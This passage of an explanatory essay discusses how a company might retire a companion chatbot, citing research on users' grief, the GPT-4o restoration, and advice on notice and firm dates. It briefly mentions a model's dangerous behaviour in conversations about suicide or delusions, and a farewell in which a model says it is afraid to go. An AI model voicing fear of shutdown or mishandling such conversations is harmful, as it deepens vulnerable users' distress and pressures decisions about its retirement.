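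The disagreement is easier to resolve if the company separates the dangerous behaviour from the model's familiar personality. It can send conversations about suicide or delusions to a safer model immediately, stop offering the old model to new users, and let existing users keep it for ordinary conversation for a few more weeks. If it can't control the dangerous behaviour this way, it should withdraw the model at once and focus on supporting the people who lose it. Users' attachment to a model doesn't justify leaving a known danger in place for months, though it is a good reason to give them notice and help.

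The extra weeks are useful only if the company uses them to help users. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a forum summary of work by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, lists advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of past chats among their recommendations. The company could also tell users plainly what will change and refer struggling users to human support. A farewell from the chatbot would need careful testing, because a model that says it is afraid to go could make the loss much worse.

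A model's retirement date should be firm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a change was reversible could get stuck in repeated attempts to undo it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 relieved many people, but it also gave them reason to believe that enough protest would save the model again. Six months later, some were still sending thousands of messages about it to a live podcast with Altman as a guest.
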